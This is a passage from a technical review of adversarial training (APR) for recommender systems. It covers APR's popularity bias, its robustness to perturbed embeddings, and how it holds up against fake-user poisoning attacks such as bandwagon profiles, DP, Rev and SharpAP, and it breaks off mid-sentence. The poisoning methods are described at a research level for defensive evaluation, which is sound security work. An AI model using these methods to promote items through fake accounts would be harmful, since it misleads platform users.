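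| | LastFM, BPR | LastFM, APR | MovieLens 1M, BPR | MovieLens 1M, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.2033 | 0.2421 | 0.0447 | 0.0462 |
| Items recommended | 6,220 | 3,847 | 2,247 | 1,486 |
| Entropy | 11.35 | 9.98 | 9.63 | 8.30 |

Coverage fell from 19% to 12% of the music catalogue on LastFM, a relative drop of 38%, and from 61% to 40% of the film catalogue on MovieLens, a relative drop of 34%.

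The drop in entropy corresponds to a fall of about 60% in the effective number of items recommended, from about 2,600 to 1,010 on LastFM and from about 790 to 320 on MovieLens. The effective number is the number of items that would produce the same entropy if the system recommended them all equally often, and is calculated by raising 2 to the power of the entropy. APR left out more than a third of the items that BPR had recommended to at least one user, and it also gave a larger share of its recommendations to a small group of the items that remained.

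A third measure, expected free discovery, gives credit for correct recommendations of little-known items. On LastFM it rose by 16% while nDCG rose by 19%, and on MovieLens it fell by 0.6% while nDCG rose by 3.4%. Novelty therefore lagged accuracy, but only by a few percentage points. Each user had just one hidden item, so at least nine of the ten places on every list went to items that counted as misses, and most of the narrowing probably happened in those places.

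These models had no length penalty, and the experiments cover only two datasets. Anelli and colleagues (2021), who include some of the same researchers, studied the problem more closely using the film and Amazon ratings described earlier. They found that APR reduced novelty and coverage and increased popularity bias.

### Why popular items benefit

Their explanation starts with how often each item appears in training. A triplet pushes the chosen item's vector towards the user's and the unchosen item's vector away from it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 films and 100,000 interactions, and training draws one random unchosen film for each interaction. Every film then appears as the unchosen one about 100 times per epoch. A film with 1,000 viewers appears as the chosen one 1,000 times, so it gets about 900 more pushes towards users than away from them. A film with five viewers gets about 95 more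 pushes away from users than towards them.

The same imbalance exists in BPR, but there the pushes weaken as the margins grow. With a multiplier of 0.007, a surplus of 900 pushes has the strength of about six full-sized ones. APR keeps the multipliers higher. At 0.12, the value in the earlier example of a perturbed triplet, the same surplus equals 108 full-sized pushes. The imbalance therefore keeps changing the vectors long after it would have stopped mattering under BPR.

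The number of pushes doesn't fully determine where the vectors end up, because some pushes are stronger than others. When a popular film is the unchosen one, its high score makes the margin small or negative, so the downward push is stronger than average. At some point the upward and downward pushes balance. This argument explains why switching to APR boosts popular items further, but the size of the boost has to be measured in experiments.

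It also raises the possibility that part of the accuracy gain comes from ranking popular items higher. A popular item is more likely to be the hidden one in a test, so moving popular items up a few places can improve the hit ratio by itself. A little more weight on popularity could help a model that already captures the user's tastes roughly, even though popularity alone performs poorly. On Gowalla, a list of the most popular places had a hit ratio of 0.156, against 0.507 for BPR. Comparing APR with a BPR model that has a tuned item bias could test this, since the bias lets a model favour popular items without changing their vectors.

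### Conflicting evidence on rare items

Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about less popular items. They grouped the items in Gowalla and Amazon-Book by number of interactions and found that APR and SharpCF were more accurate than BPR on items with few interactions.

Their lowest group, however, contains every item with fewer than 100 interactions. Items on Gowalla average about 25 interactions, so at least three-quarters of the catalogue must be in that group, including places that are fairly popular for this dataset. They had also removed every item with fewer than ten interactions, and these are the most likely to disappear from recommendations. APR could easily raise the group's average accuracy by improving results for items with 80 interactions, even while pushing items with 12 off every list.

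Ma and colleagues split each dataset into a sparse part, with few interactions, and a dense part, with many. APR's precision for the top ten rose in both, but more in the dense part. The gains were 0.3% (sparse) and 2.1% (dense) on Allrecipes, and 1.6% and 3.1% on MeishiChina. Methods that used photos did better in the sparse parts, presumably because a photo contains information about an item even when hardly anyone has tried it.

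### Counteracting the bias

General remedies for popularity bias work on the parts of BPR that APR leaves unchanged, so a developer could combine them with APR. One remedy balances the training triplets so that the chosen item is the less popular of the two in half of them. In the example above, the hit would then lose most of its surplus of upward pushes, and APR would have less imbalance to amplify. Another remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the model's scores correlate with popularity.

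Either remedy will probably reduce measured accuracy somewhat, because the hidden test items are as skewed towards popular ones as the training data. A fair trial would apply the same remedy to BPR and APR and compare their accuracy at equal coverage. If APR's lead disappeared, its extra accuracy would have come largely from recommending popular items more often. If APR stayed ahead, its narrower range of recommendations would be a side effect that developers could remove without losing that lead.

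## Resistance to changes in the learned vectors

A model is robust in this sense if it still ranks items well after its vectors have shifted by up to a budget ε. To measure this, researchers train a model, freeze it, add a perturbation to every user and item vector, recompute the recommendations, and report how far nDCG falls on held-out interactions. Dai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Cora, and Tang and colleagues ran one on image features. APR trains on this kind of perturbation and, as expected, does well, but the size of the benefit depends a lot on how one measures the perturbation.

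### A single step against BPR

He et al. ran this test on ordinary BPR models before they designed APR. They perturbed the vectors with either random noise or adversarial noise from the fast gradient method. To compute the gradient, they paired each interaction with one random item the user had not chosen. On Gowalla with ε = 0.4, random noise lowered nDCG by 1.6% and adversarial noise by 21.2%.

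The adversary raises the loss on training triplets without using the held-out test items, so the damage to the test rankings is a side effect. Oddly, this side effect looks much bigger than the intended one. With ε = 1 on Gowalla, test nDCG fell by 55.4%, but the share of training triplets in the right order fell by only 5.1%. On Pinterest with ε = 2, the falls were 57.8% and 10.1%.

Part of the gap comes from the measures, though overfitting, which He and colleagues blame, may also contribute. Gowalla has 52,400 items, and nDCG here counts only the top 100. If a user's hidden item is in 50th place and 1% of the catalogue moves ahead of it, the item drops to about 574th place. It then adds nothing to nDCG, even though it still outranks 98.9% of the catalogue.

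### The same test after APR

He et al. then compared BPR with APR models trained at ε = 0.5. The table shows the relative fall in nDCG under single-step perturbations.

| Budget in the test | Yelp, BPR | Yelp, APR | Pinterest, BPR | Pinterest, APR | Gowalla, BPR | Gowalla, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 2.6% | 26.3% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
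| 2 | 63.8% | 31.0% | 55.7% | 23.4% | 78.0% | 29.2% |

Under perturbations of the size used in training, APR lost 2.9% of its nDCG on Gowalla, compared with 26.3% for BPR. APR also starts from a higher nDCG, so on all three datasets the perturbed APR model is still more accurate than the unperturbed BPR model. On Gowalla, APR's nDCG falls from 0.221 to about 0.215, which is still above BPR's 0.188 before any perturbation.

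The protection weakens at larger budgets but does not disappear. At ε = 2, four times the training budget, the APR models lost less than half as much as the BPR models.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The test uses the same one-step method as the training, so a model could do well by resisting that step while remaining sensitive to others. Also, ε is an absolute length and APR makes the vectors longer, so the same ε is a smaller change relative to their length.

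### Longer vectors and a fixed budget

Multiplying every vector by c multiplies the margin by c² but the main penalties in the perturbed-margin formula by only c, so a fixed budget does less harm to longer vectors. To see how much less, shift a user's enlarged vector by δ and an item's by γ. The score is

(cp + δ) · (cq + γ) = c² (p + δ/c) · (q + γ/c).

Multiplying every vector by c > 1 multiplies every score by c², which doesn't change the ranking. Perturbing the enlarged vectors by ε therefore gives the same ranking as perturbing the original vectors in the same directions by ε/c.

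Someone could use this to make BPR look robust without training it any further. On Pinterest, BPR lost 25.1% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.5. Doubling all its vectors would cut the loss at ε = 1 to roughly 9.5%, close to APR's 7.2%, and every user would get exactly the same recommendations as before. (The figure is only approximate because the multipliers 1 − σ(m) change with the scale, which slightly alters the direction of each vector's shift.)

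On Gowalla, BPR's loss is nearly proportional to the budget, at 21.2% for ε = 0.4, 26.3% for 0.5 and 53.0% for 1. To help estimate how much of APR's protection could come from vector length alone, the next table gives the budget at which BPR would lose as much as APR if this proportionality also holds for smaller budgets.

| Budget for APR | APR's loss | Budget at which BPR loses as much | Ratio |
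|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | about 0.055 | 9 |
| 1 | 13.2% | about 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 29.2% | about 0.55 | 3.6 |

If APR only multiplied the vectors by a constant, the ratio would be roughly the same in every row. Vectors about four times as long could explain the two lower rows, but not the extra protection at 0.5, the budget APR trained on. This calculation is rough because BPR's loss may not stay proportional below 0.4. He and colleagues plot the growth in vector length on Yelp and Gowalla but don't give the vector lengths for the models in their robustness test.

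Measuring each shift relative to the vector's own length would remove this advantage, but the advantage can be real when a disturbance has a fixed size. For example, rounding every entry to one decimal place moves a vector with 64 entries by at most 0.4, which does less harm to long vectors than to short ones. But if longer vectors also move further when the system retrains, their length gives little protection against changes in the data.

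### Many small steps

In *MSAP* (2021), the published version of *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues tested APR against multi-step perturbations. Each step computes the gradient at the current perturbed vectors and moves each vector by ε/4 along it. The method then pulls back any entry that has moved more than ε from its trained value.

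They used two iterative methods from image classification. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the trained vectors, while projected gradient descent (PGD) first adds a random shift to them.

Several small steps can lower the margin further than one large step because they can change direction. In the worked example for APR, four steps of 0.125 lower the margin to −1.20, while a single step of 0.5 lowers it to −0.85. The four steps together can't move any vector further than 0.5. The first step shortens the user's vector, and the other three lengthen it.

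Anelli and colleagues trained a BPR model for 2,000 epochs. For the APR model, they took the BPR model at epoch 1,000 and trained it with APR for another 1,000 epochs. The table shows nDCG for the top ten with ε = 0.5. The BIM and PGD columns are averages over different numbers of steps.

| Dataset and model | Undisturbed | One step | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
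| LastFM, APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1010 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens 1M, BPR | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0174 | 0.0172 |
| MovieLens 1M, APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0228 | 0.0231 |

On LastFM, a one-step attack reduced nDCG by 11% for APR and 40% for BPR, while PGD reduced it by 57% and 95%. APR still helped a lot under PGD, but it no longer kept accuracy close to the original level. On MovieLens, its advantage under PGD was much smaller, with APR losing 50% and BPR 62%.

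The damage happens quickly, which the averages don't show. On LastFM, APR's nDCG under PGD was 0.1448 after 20 steps, 0.1154 after 30 and 0.1106 after 50, so most of the drop over that range came by step 30. BPR's nDCG had already fallen to 0.0080 after 25 steps. The random start made little difference, unlike in image classification. Anelli and colleagues suggest that BPR is less sensitive to where the perturbation starts because its gradients depend on differences between pairs of items.

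They also conclude that BPR has by then lost everything it learned about individual users and performs like a random recommender. This is too strong, because ten items picked at random from LastFM's 33,164 would give an nDCG of about 0.00014, and the perturbed model's 0.0080 is nearly 60 times as high. Both values look like zero on a chart that runs up to 0.25.

### What survives the perturbation

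Anelli and colleagues divided the items into four groups by popularity and measured nDCG for each. On MovieLens, PGD removed nearly all of APR's accuracy on the least popular group, while the most popular group kept 60% of its nDCG. With BPR the most popular group kept 59%, so APR gave popular films almost no extra protection in relative terms. APR did give popular items extra protection on LastFM, where the most popular group kept 43% of its nDCG with APR and 2% with BPR.

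The perturbations also changed how many different items the models recommended. With BPR on LastFM, the number of items that appeared in at least one list rose from 6,220 to 10,928 over the first 25 steps of BIM, then fell as low as 1,948 with more steps. The early steps presumably scatter the recommendations across the catalogue, so high coverage doesn't show that a perturbed model recommends well. Anelli and colleagues think that later steps push the model towards a small set of items that nobody wants.

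BPR was more stable on denser data. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* includes a test on smaller versions of MovieLens, made by removing users and items with few interactions. PGD lowered BPR's nDCG by 43.8% when 5.1% of the user–item table was filled, and by 28.9% when 13.9% was filled. Density made little difference for APR. The paper also reports that larger tables are more vulnerable, but removing users and items makes a table both smaller and denser, so the two effects can't be separated using these samples.

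### Did both tests use the same budget?

Anelli and colleagues use ε = 0.5 for both the single-step and multi-step methods, but the equations apply it differently. The single-step method limits the length of each vector's shift to 0.5. The multi-step method limits the change in each of the vector's 64 entries to 0.5. If every entry changed by the full amount, the vector would move by √64 × 0.5 = 4, or eight times the single-step limit. The paper nevertheless describes the two methods as having the same perturbation size.

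The number of steps also matters. Each step has a length of 0.125, so 25 steps in the same direction would cover 3.125, or 6.25ε. The limit on entries does not always prevent this, because a shift spread evenly over the 64 entries changes each entry by ε/32 per step and reaches the limit only after 32 steps.

The worked example shows how much this can matter even when each vector has only two entries and the limit on entries allows a shift of at most 0.71.

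| Perturbation in the worked example | Perturbed margin |
|---|---|
| One step, length at most 0.5 | −0.85 |
| Four steps of 0.125 | −1.20 |
| Worst possible, length at most 0.5 | −1.37 |
| 25 steps of 0.125, each entry limited to 0.5 | −2.25 |

The last perturbation does more damage than any perturbation of length 0.5 could, so its advantage over a single step comes partly from moving further. The vectors may have moved much less than the maximum distance in the experiments, because steps that change direction partly cancel, but Anelli and colleagues don't report the distances. Both versions of the paper contain the same equations, though the released code may not follow them exactly.

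A second experiment suggests that how far the vectors move explains much of the result. Anelli and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 25 and varied ε from 0.001 to 10. At ε ≈ 0.1, the multi-step methods did about as much damage to both BPR and APR as a single step with ε = 0.5. They conclude that the multi-step methods need only a fifth of the budget. But each step is ε/4, or 0.025, so 25 steps can move a vector by up to 0.625, slightly more than the single step does. The two methods did similar damage over similar distances if the steps mostly pointed the same way, but if the steps zigzagged, the multi-step methods did more damage for the distance moved.

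The multi-step results are therefore good evidence that APR's protection has limits, but weaker evidence that it fails against shifts no longer than ε, the limit used in training. Shortening any longer shift to ε after every step would make the comparison fair and add almost no computation.

Anyone repeating the test also has to choose the step size carefully. Elliot, a software library for testing recommenders, includes both kinds of perturbation. Its default step is 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so if each step has that length, a vector can move at most 2.5ε. The sample configuration in its documentation instead uses 20 steps of 0.00001 with a budget of 0.1. Those steps would move a vector by at most 0.0002, so even an undefended model would appear robust.

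### Training against many steps

The obvious defence is to train on multi-step perturbations too. APR, AMR and adversarially trained DeepWalk all train on single-step perturbations, and Anelli and colleagues leave defences against multi-step perturbations to future work.

One obstacle is computing time, since a perturbation with 25 steps takes 25 times as long to compute as one with a single step. Chen and colleagues already considered single-step training slow enough to justify looking for an alternative.

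It's also unclear how training on multi-step perturbations would affect accuracy. A multi-step perturbation is stronger than a single step of the same length, and APR's accuracy dropped sharply when He and colleagues raised ε above 1, so multi-step training might need a smaller ε. But multi-step perturbations are less likely to overshoot and accidentally improve the margin, and overshooting may be part of why large single steps reduce accuracy.

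### What a shift of the vectors represents

*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* tests whether a small change to a trained recommender's parameters could ruin the model. The paper gives the example of an update after new users or products join the system. The test doesn't assume an attacker who breaks into the recommender and edits its parameters.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a later dissertation by one of the researchers, describes the same work as a way to "destroy the availability" of recommenders, or their ability to give useful recommendations. The caveat is a better description, because an intruder who could rewrite every vector could choose the recommendations, and no training method would prevent that.

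An ordinary update isn't chosen to do the most harm, and its effect probably lies between those of random and adversarial noise, a wide range (1.6% to 21.2% on Gowalla at ε = 0.4). For a shift of a given size, the test measures damage near the harmful end of that range. The worst case may be more harmful still, because gradient steps can miss it. Predicting the effect of fake users from these results would also require knowing how far, and in which direction, retraining on their data moves the vectors.

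## Protection against fake users and ratings

To test a defence against poisoning, researchers add fake users to the training data, train one model with the defence and one without it, and count how many genuine users each model recommends the target item to. APR gives strong protection in some of these tests and none in others. In at least one, the attack clearly works better against APR than against an undefended model.

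### APR under four attacks

The most detailed results come from Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on adversarial collaborative filtering. They used Gowalla, Yelp2018 and MIND, a set of news-reading records. The attacker adds fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones and can't see the model's design or parameters. The five target items are unpopular and appeared in essentially nobody's top 50 before the attack. The researchers tested four attacks:

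- random profiles, where each fake user picks the target items and some items at random;
- bandwagon profiles, where each fake user picks the target items and some popular ones;
- DP, an optimised attack designed for recommenders built on neural networks;
- Rev, an optimised attack that uses gradients to adjust the fake profiles according to their effect on a trained model.

The table shows the target hit ratio for the top 50, as a percentage of users, with the standard deviation over five runs. The base model is matrix factorisation. SharpCF is Chen and colleagues' alternative to APR that needs less computation, and PamaCF is Zhang and colleagues' version of APR that gives users with longer vectors a larger budget. On MIND, Rev needed too much memory to run and SharpCF's training was unstable.

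| Dataset and attack | Undefended | APR | SharpCF | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 ± 0.030 | 0.201 ± 0.091 | 0.204 ± 0.037 | 0.070 ± 0.028 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 ± 0.027 | 0.184 ± 0.067 | 0.169 ± 0.031 | 0.064 ± 0.026 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 ± 0.020 | 0.034 ± 0.021 | 0.303 ± 0.024 | 0.021 ± 0.011 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 ± 0.097 | 0.261 ± 0.063 | 0.350 ± 0.111 | 0.079 ± 0.039 |
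| Yelp2018, random | 0.035 ± 0.007 | 0.012 ± 0.007 | 0.034 ± 0.007 | 0.010 ± 0.006 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073 ± 0.032 | 0.057 ± 0.047 | 0.072 ± 0.029 | 0.028 ± 0.022 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.223 ± 0.040 | 0.185 ± 0.038 | 0.226 ± 0.041 | 0.135 ± 0.033 |
| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153 ± 0.025 | 0.098 ± 0.048 | 0.152 ± 0.025 | 0.045 ± 0.021 |
| MIND, random | 0.032 ± 0.007 | 0.083 ± 0.013 | – | 0.012 ± 0.002 |
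| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 ± 0.017 | 0.068 ± 0.005 | – | 0.016 ± 0.002 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023 ± 0.013 | 0.008 ± 0.007 | – | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

These numbers are small. Gowalla has 29,858 users, so the DP attack on the undefended model put each target item in the top 50 of about 60 genuine users. With five target items and about 299 fake accounts, the attacker gained roughly one top-50 place per fake account.

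APR cut the DP attack's reach from about 60 people per item to 10. But when the fake users had random profiles, each item on Gowalla reached about 60 people with APR and 44 without it. The spreads overlap, so this isn't good evidence that APR helped the attacker, but there is no sign that APR protected against the attack either. On MIND, each item promoted by random profiles reached about 118 people with APR and 45 without it, an increase much too large to be noise.

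APR lowered the target hit ratio in seven of the eleven tests and raised it in four. The ranges with and without APR (mean plus or minus one standard deviation) overlap in all but four tests. In those four, APR lowered the ratio for DP on Gowalla, random profiles on Yelp2018 and bandwagon profiles on MIND, but raised it for random profiles on MIND. The type of attack alone therefore doesn't predict whether APR will help.

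The increases may have the same cause as APR's bias towards popular items. If every fake user on Gowalla picks the target item, it gains about 299 interactions, while the average item has about 25. APR may then boost it as it boosts other popular items. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because APR nearly stopped the DP attack, in which fake users promote the same kind of item.

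The effect of APR also depends on the base model. LightGCN is a recommender that combines each vector with those of its neighbours in the network of users and items. When Zhang and colleagues added APR to LightGCN on Gowalla, the target hit ratio fell under all four attacks. Under random profiles, for example, it fell from 0.234% to 0.089%. With NeuMF, it fell from 0.404% to 0.094% under random profiles but rose from 0.210% to 0.426% under Rev.

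This unevenness is consistent with Xu, Wu and Lian's view that adversarial training is weak against poisoning. They instead train the model as usual, then fine-tune it on neighbouring training data just before each recommendation.

### Accuracy without protection

SharpCF gave no measurable protection in these tests. On Gowalla, the target hit ratio was higher with SharpCF than with no defence under all four attacks, and on Yelp2018 the ratio was almost the same with and without it. Yet on unpoisoned Gowalla data, SharpCF raised recall (the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20) from 11.35% to 13.20%, slightly more than APR did. Better accuracy from SharpCF or APR is therefore not evidence of resistance to poisoning.

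Accuracy during an attack also reveals little. Under random profiles, recall for the undefended model on Gowalla was 11.31%, practically unchanged.

An oddity in the accuracy results makes the undefended baseline harder to trust. On Gowalla, the baseline's nDCG was 7.16% on clean data and about the same under random and bandwagon profiles, but it rose to 8.17% under DP and 8.19% under Rev. LightGCN's nDCG rose similarly, from 8.27% to 10.10% and 10.25%. There is no obvious reason why adding 1% fake users to promote five items would improve everybody's recommendations by 14% to 24%. The models in the DP and Rev tests may have had different training settings, so it's safer to compare defences under one attack than to compare the attacks with each other.

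### Budgets that differ between users

PamaCF is much more consistent than APR. It lowered the target hit ratio in all eleven tests, by about 68% on average, and its range overlaps with that of the undefended model only under bandwagon profiles on Yelp2018.

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of 44.92%. This is relative to the best alternative in each test, not to the undefended model. For the DP attack on Gowalla, for instance, PamaCF's target hit ratio is about 90% below the undefended model's but only 36% below APR's. The best alternative isn't always another defence. Under random and bandwagon profiles on Gowalla, every competing defence did worse than no defence, so the undefended model was the reference. (The results section of the same paper gives the average as 49.92%, and the eleven reductions in its main table average 48.9%.)

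It's harder to say why PamaCF does better. The researchers picked the budget for both methods from values between 0.1 and 1. PamaCF's best maximum was larger than APR's best single budget, though a user with a vector of average length gets only half of that maximum. Without target hit ratios for APR at several budgets, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from varying the budget between users and how much comes from choosing a better budget.

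Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, varied the budget by a different rule, after first examining which users an attack affects. They trained models on Gowalla with random or bandwagon fake profiles for 300 epochs and checked every 30 epochs whether each user's top 50 recommendations contained a target item. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at all ten checks. Most of those affected at some point changed status several times. The target hit ratio may therefore depend on when training stops, which could contribute to the large spreads in the table.

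They also found that an attack was more likely to affect users with a low training loss. They attribute this to the model fitting those users' histories so closely that it also picks up the false associations planted by the fake users. Their method, vulnerability-aware training (VAT), is meant to give these users larger perturbations. However, the formula as printed does the reverse, giving users with a below-average loss less than half of the maximum budget and users with an above-average loss more than half. The released code may differ.

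With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, VAT's target hit ratios were 0.121% under random profiles, 0.101% under bandwagon profiles, 0.028% under DP and 0.103% under Rev, all lower than those of the undefended model and APR. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 21.53% relative to the best alternative across all their tests of VAT. PamaCF did at least as well as VAT in all eleven tests with matrix factorisation.

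In absolute terms, VAT protected less well where attacks were stronger. With LightGCN on Yelp2018, the Rev attack had a target hit ratio of 1.761% against the undefended model, 1.139% against APR and 0.927% against VAT. Even with VAT, each target item reached about 290 people.

A case study of two users in the VAT paper illustrates the problem with a single budget. With ε = 0.2, APR preserved the recommendations of a user the attack didn't affect but failed to protect one it did affect. With ε = 0.7, it protected the affected user but made the other user's recommendations worse. Two chosen cases can't show how common this conflict is, but they suggest that a budget tuned for accuracy may be too small for defence.

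The same six researchers wrote the PamaCF and VAT papers, and the two papers share nearly all their baseline figures, so VAT's results don't independently confirm PamaCF's.

### A test with stronger attacks

An attacker who can't see the real model has to optimise the fake profiles on a substitute, and profiles that work well there may have little effect on the real model. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the same idea that APR uses for defence. Its attack, SharpAP, shifts the substitute's parameters, within a budget, in the direction that makes the fake profiles least effective, then improves the profiles against the shifted model. Profiles that still work after the worst small shift should also work on a wider range of real models.

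They tested three defences on MovieLens 1M with 1% fake users and averaged the results over ten runs. The defences were PamaCF; APT, Wu and colleagues' method of adding helpful users; and a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses user profiles into a few dimensions. They didn't test APR itself. The next table gives the target hit ratio for the top ten, as a percentage, under a gradient-based attack called RevAdv, with and without SharpAP.

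| Model and attack | Undefended | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.16 |

The paper repeats the test with two other attacks, making twelve comparisons in all. PamaCF gave the lowest target hit ratio in ten of them and APT in the other two. But PamaCF's reductions were only 3% to 19%, far below the 68% average in its inventors' tests.

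Most of this gap comes from the choice of target items. Zhang and colleagues' targets were in no one's list before the attack, so the attack caused every appearance. Xie and colleagues picked targets at random, and some were already in people's lists. They report that RevAdv raised the hit ratio on BPR by 16%, which implies it was about 1.08% before the attack. RevAdv therefore added about 0.17 percentage points, and PamaCF removed 0.06 of them, or about 35%. The same calculation gives 48% for BPR with SharpAP, 57% for LightGCN and 40% for LightGCN with SharpAP. So in this test PamaCF cancelled between about a third and just over half of each attack's effect, which is useful protection but less than in the original experiments.

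SharpAP usually strengthened an attack more than PamaCF weakened it. On BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP reached 1.46% against PamaCF, more than the 1.25% that plain RevAdv reached with no defence. The same was true in five of the six pairings of an attack and a model.

Xie and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at one group of users, promoting items to women but not to men. For popular target items on BPR, the gap between the two groups' hit ratios was 1.12 percentage points before any attack and 3.62 under RevAdv with SharpAP. PamaCF reduced the gap to 2.34, again removing about half of the increase.

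### Detection and denoising

Other defences try to clean the data instead of changing how the model learns. Zhang and colleagues tested three on the same data as APR. GraphRfi is a detector that combines a graph neural network with a random forest. LLM4Dec, a detector based on a large language model, needs item descriptions, so they tested it only on MIND. StDenoise removes interactions between users and items whose vectors are dissimilar.

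GraphRfi made little difference with matrix factorisation, where its range overlaps with the undefended model's in all eleven tests. It learned to recognise fake users from examples of random profiles, but even under that attack the target hit ratio on Gowalla was 0.159%, compared with 0.148% for the undefended model. It did better with LightGCN, where the same ratio fell from 0.234% to 0.099% under random profiles.

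On MIND, LLM4Dec was clearly better than APR under random profiles (0.020% against 0.083%), again the kind of attack it trained on. APR was better under bandwagon profiles (0.068% against 0.083%) and DP (0.008% against 0.019%), although the spreads overlap for DP. These two results fit the usual argument for adversarial training, that it needs no examples of the attack. On the same evidence, though, APR can fail badly under random profiles, the simplest attack.

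Denoising had the most extreme results. Under bandwagon profiles on MIND, it reduced the target hit ratio from 0.169% to 0.040%, a better result than APR's. On Gowalla and Yelp2018, it made all eight attacks more successful. (The VAT paper gives 0.015% instead of 0.108% for random profiles on Yelp2018, which would be an improvement. Both papers give the same spread of 0.038, so one of the averages is probably a misprint.) With LightGCN on Yelp2018, denoising raised Rev's target hit ratio from 1.761% to 5.965%, or from about 560 people per item to 1,890. One possible reason is that optimised fake profiles are more consistent with the learned vectors than real people's habits are, so the filter removes genuine interactions and keeps fake ones.

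Both kinds of cleaning also reduce accuracy somewhat. On undisturbed Gowalla data, recall fell from 11.35% to about 10.4% with GraphRfi and 10.5% with StDenoise, while APR raised it to 13.06%.

A detector can work much better if it is trained on the attack it has to detect. In *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, Entezari and Papalexakis used the Rev attack to add 131 fake users to the 13,100 genuine ones in a smaller version of Gowalla. They compressed each user's profile to 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on users known to be real or fake. The classifier caught about 85% of the fake users.

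The target items here were among the most popular 5%, and the attack raised their hit ratio from 10.2% to 14.2%. Removing the detected users lowered it to 11.0%, cancelling about four-fifths of the attack's effect without reducing overall accuracy. GraphRfi, trained on random profiles, had reduced Rev's target hit ratio on Gowalla by only 16%. The datasets, targets and detectors all differ, but the contrast suggests that a detector's success depends heavily on whether it was trained on the attack.

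Entezari and Papalexakis also tried a method that needs no examples. It splits the table of users and items into small patches and replaces each with a simpler approximation, which keeps the broad patterns and discards the details. The method assumes that a few fake users affect mainly the details. Moderate smoothing brought the hit ratio down to 10.9%, about as far as the detector did, with a small loss of accuracy. Stronger smoothing lowered that ratio to slightly below its level before the attack, but the overall hit ratio fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. They didn't compare either method with APR.

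### Attackers who know the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker optimises fake users for an undefended model, and the platform then trains a defended one. This favours the defence, because a real attacker who suspects that the platform uses APR could optimise them against a model trained with APR.

The VAT paper includes one test of this kind. It adapts the DP attack to the defence and repeats the experiment on Gowalla.

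| Target hit ratio on Gowalla | Ordinary DP attack | Adaptive DP attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing defence | 0.034 ± 0.021 | 0.049 ± 0.024 |
| VAT | 0.028 ± 0.007 | 0.033 ± 0.004 |

Both figures for the adaptive attack are still far below the 0.201% that the ordinary attack reached with no defence. VAT's target hit ratio was slightly higher, and so slightly worse, under the adaptive attack, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that VAT performs better under it. Its lead over the best competing defence did grow, from 17% to 33%, because that defence weakened more. They don't name the competitor in the adaptive test, but in the ordinary one it was APR.

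This is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one dataset, and DP was already the attack that APR handled best on Gowalla. The paper gives few details of how the attack adapts. The researchers didn't adapt Rev, which they say depends too closely on the loss function. In principle, an attacker could adapt it by putting the adversarial loss into the substitute model and accepting a slower computation. Rev would be the more informative test because, on Gowalla, APR gave no protection against even the ordinary version.

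Adapting an attack to a defence can make it much more effective, as Wang, Wu and colleagues found when they attacked their own defence. SharpAP doesn't use any knowledge of PamaCF, but the damage it does already outweighs PamaCF's protection in most of SharpAP's tests. An attack that combined SharpAP with knowledge of PamaCF would presumably do more damage.

### Public datasets and newer recommenders

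All of these experiments use public datasets and models that the researchers trained themselves. A working platform may block suspicious accounts and limit how fast they act, but it also retrains repeatedly, so an attacker can watch the recommendations and try again.

Some platforms have also moved away from the models that APR was designed for. A generative recommender generates the next item's code piece by piece from a user's recent history, as a language model writes text. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2026) poisoned such models with fake histories making up 1% of the training data. On a set of Amazon industrial products, random histories ending in the target item raised its hit ratio in the top ten by 0.1 percentage points. Placing a particular popular item just before the target raised the hit ratio by 43.3 points among users whose own history ended with that popular item.

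That figure covers only users in the situation the attack targets, so it isn't comparable with the fractions of a per cent above. It does show how much an attack can achieve by linking two items instead of promoting one item to everybody. APR can't be applied unchanged to such a model, because it uses a history and item codes instead of a learned vector for each user and each item. The closest equivalent would be to perturb the vectors for the pieces of each code, as Miyato and colleagues did with word vectors.

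### Guarantees against any attack

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack with up to a stated number of fake users, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody has thought to try. Song and colleagues' certified radius for knowledge graphs is a guarantee of this type for shifted vectors, but it doesn't establish how many false facts would shift a vector by that radius.

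PORE (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies recommenders directly against fake users. It guarantees that at least r of the N items recommended to a user without an attack will still be recommended under one, where r falls as the number of fake users grows. It does this by training many recommenders on small random parts of the data and combining their recommendations by vote.

A simplified version with a single recommendation shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose there are n genuine users, and each model trains on s users drawn at random, plus the person who will get the recommendation. After an attacker adds e fake users, a model's sample contains none of them with probability

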